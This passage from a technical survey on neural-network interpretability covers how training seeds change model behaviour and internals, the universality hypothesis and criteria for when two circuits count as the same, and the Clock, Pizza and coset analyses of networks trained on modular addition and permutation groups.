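D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment to pretraining. They pretrained five copies of a larger BERT with different seeds and fine-tuned each 20 times per task. Scores on HANS again varied widely and depended systematically on the pretraining seed. On a task that asks which person a pronoun refers to, the 100 models were all between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent accurate. But the correlation between the gender they associated with each profession and the actual share of women in it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. More accurate models did not consistently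 show stronger or weaker gender associations.

Some of the spread between runs comes from the finite test set, which happens to suit some runs better than others, rather than from the models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separated the two sources by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on paraphrase recognition. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test data. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from differences between the trained models. Differences between runs on small stress tests can also be due to chance. D'Amour and colleagues found that a classifier of skin conditions varied more between seeds for some skin types than overall, but chance seemed an unlikely explanation for only one type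 (p = 0.03), and they called the result exploratory.

### What later studies with many seeds found

The BERT models are old and small by current standards, and McCoy's 100 runs all started from the same pretrained model. Later projects repeated the pretraining with different seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues found their 50 Pythia runs "largely stable", with accuracy generally consistent across seeds for models of the same size. The only two outliers, both with 410 million parameters, had sudden spikes in their loss.

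The individual answers were less stable than the accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of models trained with different seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5, which would mean agreement on about 62 per cent of questions if the models spread their answers evenly over four options.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities from five of the ten seeds at each model size. The runs became more alike until about step 256, when they were mostly reproducing overall word frequencies. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they began to use context and diverged sharply while the loss kept falling, so each run was fitting the data better in its own way. Runs of the larger models then slowly became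 more alike again, while runs of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun. Predictions differed most for rare words and for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Larger models also vary. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even with a fixed data order. Perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, was relatively stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, three runs at 3 billion parameters had average scores within half a point of each other but differed by 1.6 points on a grammar test. The largest set of runs that van der Wal and colleagues list has ten models with 7 billion parameters, and its checkpoints are not public. The evidence from repeated training therefore comes from models far smaller than current frontier models.

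The labels on published runs also need checking. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found that nine variants of the 160-million-parameter Pythia all went through a phase of below-chance accuracy on sentences with a repeated name, with lows between 14.7 and 36.3 per cent. Three of the nine were "weight-seed" variants, meant to differ in their initial weights. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), the released weight-seed checkpoints vary neither the initial weights nor the data order, so these three are weaker evidence that the dip recurs with different initial weights. The same paper reports that repeating the original training with the same seed and software version on different hardware produced a noticeably different model.

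Yang and Park (2026) demonstrate underspecification in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the coordinates. The runs differed only in initial weights and data order, and their final losses were within a 5 per cent band.

Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines that connect cities. Each training example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, and the test examples mixed the two groups. Accuracy on this test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Pretraining loss predicted this accuracy poorly, since only 2 of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised well. Accuracy on new examples of the trained kind was no better a predictor. The median was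 0.89, and even models that failed the mixed test scored high.

### From different behaviour to different mechanisms

If two networks give different outputs for the same input, their computations must differ somewhere, but the outputs alone don't show where or by how much. Suppose two copies of BERT are identical except for the final threshold. One answers "yes" when its internal score for "the second sentence follows" is above 0.6, and the other only when it is above 0.8. If every subject-object swap scores 0.7, the first copy gets every swap wrong and the second gets every swap right. The two linear models above also use the same method, a weighted sum, and differ only in their weights.

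McCoy's models probably differ by more than a threshold. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that dividing the models by their scores on the variable part of HANS gives essentially the same two groups as dividing them by loss basin. A basin is a region of low-loss weight settings separated from other such regions by settings with higher loss. Separate basins don't prove that the mechanisms differ, because renumbering a network's neurons also moves it to another place in weight space without changing what it computes. But all 100 models started from the same pretrained weights, so renumbering is an unlikely explanation here.

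To test the cause directly, Yang and Park took two models that generalised poorly and trained their fifth-layer activations to match those of a model that generalised well, keeping this constraint during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the combined test rose to 0.28 and 0.27. It stayed low when the models were instead trained to match their own earlier activations, so the constraint alone did not produce the gain. In Pythia models with 160 million parameters, copying a stronger run's activations raised accuracy on a test of two-step questions to 0.403, compared with 0.256 for the same kind of control, but copying early layers had no effect. These experiments locate an important difference in the activations of particular layers but do not identify the circuit that uses them.

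Similar behaviour is also weak evidence of similar internals. Yang and Park trained the same two poor models to match the good model's predictions instead of its activations. The poor models' top predictions then agreed with the good model's on 83 to 84 per cent of tokens, up from 81, but their accuracy on the combined test stayed at 0.07. Two models can therefore become more alike in their predictions without acquiring the same ability to learn a new task. The match was far from complete, so the experiment does not show what identical outputs would have done.

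A mechanism can even change within a single training run while the behaviour stays much the same. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed how Pythia models choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". A model with 1 billion parameters was 99.0 per cent accurate after 2,000 steps and 94.8 per cent after 143,000, when training ended. Two attention heads controlled the choice early in training, and a different head did so later. But many of the neurons involved stayed the same, so an early explanation that named the neurons would have remained more accurate than one that named the heads.

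Some internal differences have almost no effect on behaviour. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) examined small transformers trained with different seeds and found attention heads whose output is cancelled by later weights. Nothing in training pushes these heads' weights towards the same values, so they diverge between seeds. The heads account for a substantial part of the measured distance between the networks' weights but essentially none of the difference between the networks' outputs.

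## The universality hypothesis and what counts as the same mechanism

Changing the seed can alter what a model does and how it does it, but many interpretability researchers still expect separately trained networks to have much in common internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on vision networks, gave this universality hypothesis its best-known wording: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The essay called the claim speculative and compared it to Theodor Schwann's 1839 theory of cells. Two of Schwann's three claims have survived, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a bold claim was worth stating despite the risk of being wrong.

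Their evidence was two kinds of feature from the early layers of networks that classify photographs. A curve detector responds to a curved edge at one orientation, and a family of them covers every orientation. A high-low frequency detector responds to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth colour on the other, which helps find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues showed examples of both in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen a couple of low-level features recur in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet images.

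Researchers made a detailed case that these neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. They generated images that strongly activate the neurons, tested the neurons on synthetic curves, and used the weights to work out how the neurons detect curves. At each point along its curve, a detector receives positive input from detectors in earlier layers with a similar orientation and negative input from those with an opposing one. Neurons with weights set by hand to follow this description largely reproduced the originals.

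Olah and colleagues had done no comparable analysis of the other networks, and they called their evidence for universality anecdotal. They argued that correlated activations would not have been enough, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector could respond to many of the same photographs. A proper test would identify several features, show that those same features form in many models, and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

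### What depends on the claim

Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. Similarly, biologists might study only a few important species if every species had cells with different organelles. If the truth were in between, some lessons would carry over between models and others would not. Olah and colleagues concluded that the failure of universality would change which research makes sense but would not be "completely fatal" to the study of circuits.

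Sawant and Krejčí are much more pessimistic in their survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (July 2026). They call universality a fundamental premise of the field and write that without it, efforts to understand large language models would be "practically doomed to failure". Each network could then develop its own procedure for the same task, they argue, which would make the search for circuits combinatorially unsolvable.

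This conclusion is too strong. A correct account of one network's circuit remains correct even if other networks work differently. Having to start afresh with each network would take a lot of work, but it would not make any single network impossible to analyse. The two works also describe different failures. Sawant and Krejčí's version covers only similar networks trained on similar data, while *Zoom In* extends the claim to different models and tasks. If even the narrower version failed, a developer who retrained a model with a new seed could find that no explanation of the old model applied to the new one.

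### Matching the neurons of four networks

Researchers had tested the idea before the essay gave it its current name. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same architecture, a modified AlexNet, from different random initial weights. All four reached nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent.

Li and colleagues recorded each neuron's activations over the validation images and correlated each neuron in one network with every neuron in the same layer of another. In these layers, a "neuron" is a channel, which applies one pattern detector at every position in the image. Comparing every pair meant that the order of the neurons didn't matter, and correlation ignores differences in scale. They then paired the neurons in two ways. The first matched each neuron with its most correlated counterpart, even if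 several neurons shared that counterpart. The second allowed each neuron only one partner and maximised the total correlation.

Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts, with correlations close to 1, while others had none. The share of neurons with no match above a correlation of 0.5 was 17 per cent in the first layer, 37 in the second, 63 in the third, 92 in the fourth and 75 in the fifth. Mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave qualitatively similar results.

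Where the two pairings disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggested that networks may represent the same thing with different numbers of neurons. If one network uses six neurons for human faces and another uses five, one-to-one matching will pair one of the six with an unrelated neuron.

Li and colleagues tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons predicted each neuron with a squared error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons gave an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372. Predictions for the later layers were poor even without the penalty, and they could not say whether those layers really differed between the networks or the mapping had trained badly.

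They concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes, and that small groups of neurons in different networks span the same subspaces even though the individual neurons do not match one to one. The evidence for shared subspaces comes mainly from the first two layers. The fur-and-dog problem applies here too, since a high correlation on ImageNet does not prove that two neurons detect the same thing.

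### Strong and weak universality

Li's results could support or undermine universality, depending on how much the hypothesis requires. *A Toy Model of Universality* separates two versions. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that common principles govern what networks learn, while the features and circuits a given network uses to implement them are somewhat arbitrary.

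Let C(f) be the set of circuits in network f. For any two networks f and g trained in similar ways, strong universality requires

C(f) = C(g).

Weak universality only requires a family K of circuits such that C(f) ⊆ K for every such network. If K contained every possible circuit, the claim would be true but useless. The claim is informative when K has a short description and excludes most of the ways a network might have done the task. In the paper's experiments, networks trained on group operations used one general method but learned different parts of it, which the researchers took as evidence for the weak version and against the strong one.

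Under strong universality, the second of the two teams with language models could adopt the first team's circuit diagram. Under weak universality, it would have a list of candidates and would still need to find out which of them its own model uses.

Neither version covers the part of the original claim about tasks. Rai and colleagues describe evidence that circuits for two different language tasks share some components, such as induction heads. A model could reuse its components across tasks even if no other model had the same components.

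### Levels of sameness

Neither version specifies what makes two circuits "the same". The strictest criterion counts two networks as the same only if all their weights are equal, while the loosest requires only that they give the same output for every input. Intermediate criteria compare units, directions, subspaces, circuit structure, or algorithms.

A small example separates these levels. Let ReLU(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Three networks compute |x|, the distance of a number from zero:

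A: ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

B: ½·ReLU(−2x) + ⅓·ReLU(3x)

C: 2·ReLU(x) − x

Network B is network A with its two hidden units swapped and rescaled. The rescaling doesn't change the output because ReLU(3x) = 3·ReLU(x), so a smaller output weight cancels a larger input weight. Network C has one hidden unit and a skip connection, which carries x directly to the output. For x = 3, A computes 3 + 0 and C computes 6 − 3. For x = −3, both compute 0 + 3.

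| Level | What has to match | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every weight | No | No |
| Units | The hidden units, up to order and scale | Yes | No, C has no unit for ReLU(−x) |
| Directions | The directions in which activations move for each feature, and the angles between them | Yes | No, the angle is 90° in A and 135° in C |
| Subspaces | The internal state, up to an invertible linear map | Yes | Yes, if the skip value counts |
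| Circuit structure | The components and their connections | Yes | No |
| Algorithm | The steps of the computation | Yes | Depends on the detail |
| Behaviour | The output for every input | Yes | Yes |

The result for subspaces depends on whether the value on the skip connection counts as part of C's internal state. A's state is the pair (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)). If the skip value counts, C's state is (ReLU(x), x). Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), one linear map turns A's pair into C's, and another turns it back. A researcher who looked only at hidden units would find two numbers in A and one in C, with no linear map from C's number back to A's pair.

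The linear map does not preserve angles. In A, a growing positive input moves the state along (1, 0) and a growing negative input moves it along (0, 1), so the two directions are 90° apart. In C, the directions are (1, 1) and (0, −1), which are 135° apart.

A and C use different algorithms. A separates positive from negative inputs and flips the negative ones, while C doubles the positive part and subtracts the input. But "keep the size and drop the sign" correctly describes both, and under that description they are the same algorithm.

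The levels do not form a hierarchy, because A and C match as subspaces but not as circuits. Even a unit that both networks share can have a different role in each. If ReLU(x) is removed and the input is 3, A outputs 0 and C outputs −3. Ablating the same unit can therefore have different effects in two networks that behave identically.

### Interpretive equivalence

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose an algorithm-level criterion for determining whether two networks share an interpretation without first writing that interpretation down. If this worked, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a large one that passed the test.

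Sun and Toneva define an interpretation as a simplified causal description of a circuit that reproduces the circuit's output within a stated error. An implementation is any circuit that fits the description. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. One circuit can fit several interpretations and one interpretation can fit several circuits, so comparing single pairs is ambiguous, and Sun and Toneva compare whole sets of implementations instead.

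For approximate equivalence, they use the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of implementations, which is the largest distance from any implementation in either set to the nearest member of the other set. The interpretations are ε-approximately equivalent if this distance is below ε.

Whether two networks count as having the same mechanism depends on how much detail an interpretation must include. If the interpretation is the circuit itself and only one way of aligning it with the network is allowed, the interpretation has a single implementation, so equivalent networks must have the same weights. If the interpretation treats the whole model as one box and any alignment is allowed, every circuit with the right output is an implementation. Networks A and C would be equivalent only under the second standard.

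Nobody can list all implementations of an interpretation, so the practical procedure, called Congruity, samples them. It makes variants of each network by changing components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the interpretation intact. Each round then makes two checks. The first is whether one variant of the first network is at least as close to another variant of that network as it is to a variant of the second. The second check swaps the two networks. The distance is the error left when a linear map predicts the internal activations of one network from those of the other. If s is the number of checks that succeed in n rounds, the score is

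1 − |s/n − 1|.

When the two networks' variants are indistinguishable, each check succeeds about half the time, so s/n is about 1 and the score is near 1. When variants always resemble their own network more than the other, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 transformers for each. Pairs of transformers that used the same method had high scores. Pairs that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined a sorting method with a counting method averaged 0.01. The score therefore distinguished broad families of methods as well as individual ones.

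The second test used indirect object identification, the task the two teams had studied. Earlier studies had reported one circuit for GPT-2 small and medium and a different one for the Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models scored higher than expected against GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

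A third test compared GPT-2's prediction of different kinds of token with part-of-speech tagging. The score across all tokens was 0.48. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, and no different for articles and prepositions. Nobody knew the right answer in advance, so the result shows how one might use the method rather than whether it works.

The theory behind the procedure relates the distance between interpretations, d_interp, to the distance between internal activations, d_repr:

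d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d_repr + error terms

d_interp ≥ (d_repr − error terms) / (L + 1).

Each κ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation, and L limits how much a small change in a circuit can alter the activations. The first bound guarantees similar interpretations only if the activations are close and both κ values are small. If an interpretation is vague enough to have very different implementations, κ is large and the bound guarantees little, even when the activations are close. In the |x| example, d_repr between A and C is zero if the skip value counts, although their detailed methods differ.

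A practical limitation of Congruity is that it requires a circuit that has already been found. In the GPT-2 and Pythia test, Sun and Toneva used the earlier studies to identify which components they could safely change. The second team could skip working out what each component does, but it would still have to find the components that matter.

### Stating which changes do not count

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) address the same difficulty for representations. They argue that a claim about a representation is incomplete until the researcher states which transformations leave the representation the same. These transformations form a group, which means that each can be undone and applying any two in succession gives another transformation in the group.

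A complete claim in their scheme has four parts: the group G, the kind of object that the researcher extracts (such as a direction or a subspace), the procedure F that extracts it, and the property P that the researcher asserts of it. For a representation φ, a transformation g in G and an extracted object m, the parts must satisfy

F(g·φ) = g·F(φ) and P(g·m) = P(m).

If someone rotates all the activations, the extracted direction must rotate with them, and a true claim about it must stay true.

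Yao and colleagues compare three groups, each contained in the one before. The affine group allows any invertible linear map and any shift, so it preserves the dimension of a subspace but not angles. The similarity group allows only rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and shifts, so it also preserves angles. The isometry group excludes scaling as well, so it also preserves lengths. A and C have the same representation under the affine group but not under the other two. Two researchers who disagreed about whether A and C were "the same" might have different groups in mind.

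The kind of direction also matters. A linear probe gives a direction for reading a feature out of the activations, while a steering vector gives a direction in which to push them. Researchers often compare the two directly because both are lists of d numbers, but they transform differently under a change of basis. In network C, negative inputs move the state along (0, −1), but the readout that recovers ReLU(−x) is along (1, −1), because ReLU(x) − x = ReLU(−x). The angle between the directions for positive and negative inputs is therefore 135° if we use the directions in which the state moves and 45° if we use the readouts. In network A, both angles are 90°.

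Researchers are not entirely free to choose the group, because some changes to the weights leave the model's function intact, and a claim about the model has to remain true under those changes. For example, suppose an attention head has the keys (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the query (1, 1), which give scores of 4 and 2. Dividing the first coordinate of every key by 3 and multiplying the first coordinate of every query by 3 leaves both scores unchanged, but the cosine between the two keys falls from 0.8 to 0. The cosine therefore depends on which of these equivalent sets of weights the model has, so it doesn't describe the computation.

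Yao and colleagues accept that training returns one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that model. But they argue that anyone who attributes the geometry to more than that one run must show that it is stable across seeds and training runs, which they say researchers rarely do.

Their paper makes an argument and audits existing methods, but it does not test whether the stated group changes what researchers conclude in practice. It also says little about when two circuits or algorithms match. It does agree with Sun and Toneva on the main point, that a claim that two networks work the same way has no definite truth value until someone specifies the level of detail and the differences to ignore.

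### Where a large Rashomon set and universality conflict

Once the levels are specified, we can see that a large Rashomon set is compatible with weak universality. Suppose six different circuits can solve a task, and a network gets the right answer with any one of them or any combination. That gives 63 possible combinations, each with many weight settings. The Rashomon set is then large and its members differ internally, but they all draw their circuits from the same six.

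Even strong universality can hold when the Rashomon set is large, because it concerns only the models that training produces. For example, when the linear model with two equal inputs is trained with weight decay, every run ends at the same weights, although many other weights predict at least as well.

Strong universality conflicts with the Rashomon effect if it is extended to every member of the Rashomon set. For |x|, networks A and C are counterexamples to that claim at the level of circuits in any class that contains both. Strong universality about trained networks also conflicts with a Rashomon effect among independent runs, because it is false for a task if two runs of the same recipe return equally accurate models with different circuits. A difference at another level would not refute it. For example, runs of the same linear model without weight decay share an algorithm but can differ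 in which input matters more.

Weak universality is harder to refute. It would fail if new runs kept producing circuits outside any family that researchers could describe. No finite number of runs can confirm or refute it, since a family that covers the first fifty networks may not cover the next one, and a more general description may later cover all of them.

### Do connected models share a core?

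Garipov and colleagues showed in 2018 that a simple curve through low-loss weight settings often connects two separately trained networks. In *Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge*, Udell, Park and NickyP (2022) conjectured that all the models on such a connected ridge share one "skeleton", the subnetwork of weights and neurons that a model cannot lose without a large rise in loss. They reasoned that a model's internal machinery has no opportunity to change radically if the model changes in small steps and its loss never rises. If this were true, an explanation of the skeleton would apply to every model on the ridge, and the Rashomon set itself would be a reason to trust explanations across models.

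Udell and colleagues tested this conjecture during a research sprint of a week and a half. They took two networks trained on CIFAR-10 and applied an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them towards zero. They then deleted the weights below a threshold. If this had left the same subnetwork in both, the networks should also have responded similarly to unfamiliar images, so the researchers compared the predictions of 56 versions on handwritten digits. Cosine similarities were generally above 0.6, but the researchers found no sign that pruning had made the networks converge. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because the test compared outputs and not the remaining subnetworks.

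A reader, Charlie Steiner, raised the more basic objection that a network with many unused neurons could gradually build a second mechanism in them, then strengthen it while weakening the first. Udell and colleagues had considered models with two skeletons, but argued that a fully optimised model has no second mechanism in reserve. In reply to Steiner, Park accepted that such a transition could happen.

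The |x| networks provide an explicit case. Take a network with both hidden units and a skip connection of weight s:

f_s(x) = (1 − s)·ReLU(x) + (1 + s)·ReLU(−x) + s·x.

For positive x, the output is (1 − s)x + sx = x. For negative x, it is −(1 + s)x + sx = −x. The network therefore computes |x| exactly for every s. At s = 0 it is network A, and at s = −1 it is network C with an unused second unit. Moving s from 0 to −1 turns A into C while the loss stays at zero, although A needs both hidden units and C needs one unit and the skip connection.

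An L1 penalty would not make networks A and C converge. When each unit's input and output weights have the same size, the absolute weights sum to 4 in A and about 3.83 in C, and the sum is above 4 along most of the path between them. A small penalty would leave each network close to where it started, and their skeletons would still differ.

Two good models can also be disconnected, meaning that every continuous path between their weights passes through worse models. If a network computes a·b·x and the correct output is x, the weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both perfect, but any continuous path between them passes through a = 0, where the output is always zero. The two networks still work in the same way, since they differ only in the sign of their hidden unit. Being connected is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two models to work in the same way.

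## Networks trained on modular addition and other group operations

The three networks for |x| were small enough to compare by hand, but nobody had trained them. Researchers have made similar comparisons between networks trained on small mathematical tasks. The most studied task is modular addition, which adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. For example, 20 + 50 is 11 modulo 59, because 70 − 59 = 11.

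Addition modulo 59 has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible input pairs, so researchers can test a network on every pair and know the right answer. A network that also correctly adds pairs held out of training must have learned a rule. Several different rules would work, and the networks are small enough that a researcher can try to account for every neuron.

### The Clock

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two rules for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues had already found the first in a small transformer. Zhong and colleagues called it the Clock because it adds numbers the way we add hours on a clock face.

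The embedding, the network's first step, places each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k is the frequency. At frequency 1, consecutive numbers are 6.1° apart, so 20 is at 122.0° and 50 is at 305.1°.

The network then adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, according to the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

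sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).

The coordinates of 20 are (−0.530, 0.848) and those of 50 are (0.575, −0.818). The identities give (0.389, 0.921), the position of 11 at 67.1°.

Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c a logit, the score that it converts into a probability. The Clock's logit is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c = a + b. Here it is 1 for c = 11 but 0.994 for 10 and 12, so a small error could change the answer. Networks avoid this by adding the logits from several frequencies, because numbers that are neighbours on one circle are far apart on another. With frequencies 3, 15 and 17, weighted equally, 11 scores 3 and the best wrong answers, 31 and 50, score 1.94.

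### The Pizza

The Clock algorithm must multiply a quantity computed from one input by a quantity computed from the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies value vectors by weights that depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues trained one transformer with ordinary attention, Model B, and another, Model A, whose attention gave every position the same fixed weight. Both learned to add perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but Model A could not use attention to multiply in this way.

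They concluded that Model A used a different rule, the Pizza, which starts by averaging the two points. The average lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same answer have averages on one line through the centre, so the network only has to compute which line the average is on. The regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

At frequency 17, the number 20 is at 274.6° and 50 is at 146.4°. Their average is the point (−0.377, −0.222), at an angle of 210.5° and a distance of 0.437 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 421.0°, which is equivalent to 61.0°, the angle of 11 at this frequency.

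The network can double the angle using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two hidden units are enough for each absolute value, as in network A for |x|. In the simplest version that Zhong and colleagues describe, an average (x, y) becomes

(|x| − |y|, (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2).

For 20 + 50 this is (0.155, 0.314), which points at 63.8°. That is closer to 11 than to the next number on the circle, which is at 67.1°. Model A itself used a version with more terms.

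The Pizza's logit is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c)). The extra factor is the average's distance from the centre. If two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, their average is close to the centre, so the network gets little information about which line the average is on. This happens for 20 + 50 at frequency 3. The table applies both formulas to this sum, again with equal weights.

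| Frequency | Angle between 20 and 50 | Clock logit for 11 | Pizza logit for 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 170.8° | 1 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 134.2° | 1 | 0.39 |
| 17 | 128.1° | 1 | 0.44 |
| Total | | 3 | 0.91 |
| Total for the best wrong answer | | 1.94 | 0.70 |

Both rules give 11, but the Pizza's margin is about a fifth of the Clock's. The frequencies used here are those of Model A's three main circles, with 15 in place of 44, which gives the same cosines because 44 = 59 − 15. With only these three circles, Model A got 91.4 per cent of all sums right. Its three other circles work best for the pairs the main ones handle worst, and with all six it made no errors.

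### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify networks automatically. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to the same small change in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The Pizza adds the embeddings first, so the two responses are the same and the measure is close to 1. In the Clock, the response to a change in a depends on b. Model A scored 0.994 and Model B scored 0.334.

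Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on the difference a − b. It is the typical spread of that logit among input pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread over all pairs. The Pizza's extra factor makes the logit depend on the difference, which lowers the ratio. The ratio was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B.

An intervention led to the same conclusion. When the researchers kept only one of Model A's circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall and to zero at particular values of a − b. Isolating circles in Model B also caused errors, but these errors did not depend on a − b. The Pizza formula then explained about 99 per cent of the variance in Model A's logits, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

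Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of fixed and ordinary attention to see what determines which rule a network learns. Networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. They suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention. Some networks near the boundary may use both rules, on different circles.

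This is mainly a finding about architecture, since Models A and B were not independent runs of the same training setup. It also covers only some of the trained networks. Zhong and colleagues counted the embeddings as circular in 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, and in 6 to 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers. The rest had lines or more complicated curves, which they left for later study.

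### A common algorithm for groups

Modular addition is a group operation. The 120 ways of reordering five items also form a group, called S₅, whose operation is applying one reordering and then another.

In group theory, a representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every element g so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab, or ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In interpretability, the word usually means the way activations encode an input. For modular addition, the matrix for a can be a rotation by the angle wa, and each frequency w gives a different representation. For S₅, the matrix can be a 5 × 5 grid with a 1 wherever the reordering moves item i to place j and 0 elsewhere. Representations that do not split into smaller ones are called irreducible. The 5 × 5 grids split into a trivial part and a four-dimensional "standard" representation. The "sign" representation assigns each reordering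 a single number, 1 if it is made of an even number of swaps and −1 otherwise.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. The embeddings look up ρ(a) and ρ(b), and the hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab). For each candidate c, the output layer computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The trace is largest when c = ab. With rotations, it equals 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case. With the 5 × 5 grids, it counts the items that ab and c move to the same place, which is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other.

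*A Toy Model of Universality* covers simple feed-forward networks and transformers trained on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination of architecture and group. Two groups were of modular addition, two of the symmetries of polygons, and three of reorderings. The paper examines one S₅ network in most detail. The traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in that network's logits. Removing the standard representation's ρ(ab), the matrix for the product of the two inputs, from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. The paper concludes that all the networks used the same general algorithm.

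However, the networks used different representations. Among 50 S₅ networks that differed only in seed, the sign and standard representations were the most common, three others appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. Transformers had more parameters than feed-forward networks but consistently used fewer representations.

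Many networks learned five-dimensional representations when four dimensions would have been enough, although Chughtai and colleagues had expected them to learn the simplest representations that would work. The networks also learned the standard representation more often than a variant with the same number of dimensions that performs better for the same total size of the weights. These results count as weak universality only if all the networks use the proposed algorithm.

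### The coset dispute

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup by training 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the reorderings of six items. They reached a different conclusion, finding that nearly every neuron responded to cosets.

A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 reorderings of five items that leave item 5 in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same element of the group gives a coset, such as the 24 reorderings that move item 5 to place 1.

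One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether the combined reordering moves a certain item to a certain place. The combined reordering does this if the first reordering takes the item to some intermediate place m and the second takes whatever is at m to the right destination. The neuron gives each possible m a different value (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4). It adds the value for one reordering and subtracts the value for the other, so the total is zero exactly when both reorderings use the same m. The network never multiplies matrices. There are 25 combinations of item and place, and knowing which of them hold identifies the reordering.

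The neuron applies a ReLU to this total, so it also outputs zero for pairs that disagree but give a negative total. Stander and colleagues reasoned that an absolute value would remove this ambiguity. When they replaced every ReLU with an absolute value, without retraining, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, because the values no longer cancelled, while reversing both signs changed nothing. The coset account predicts all these results, and they argue that the matrix account does not predict the effect of the absolute value.

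They also explain why the earlier evidence looked convincing. The trace of a 5 × 5 matrix counts the items that two permutations move to the same place, which equals the number of cosets of this kind that contain both permutations. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces the same logits as matrix multiplication would.

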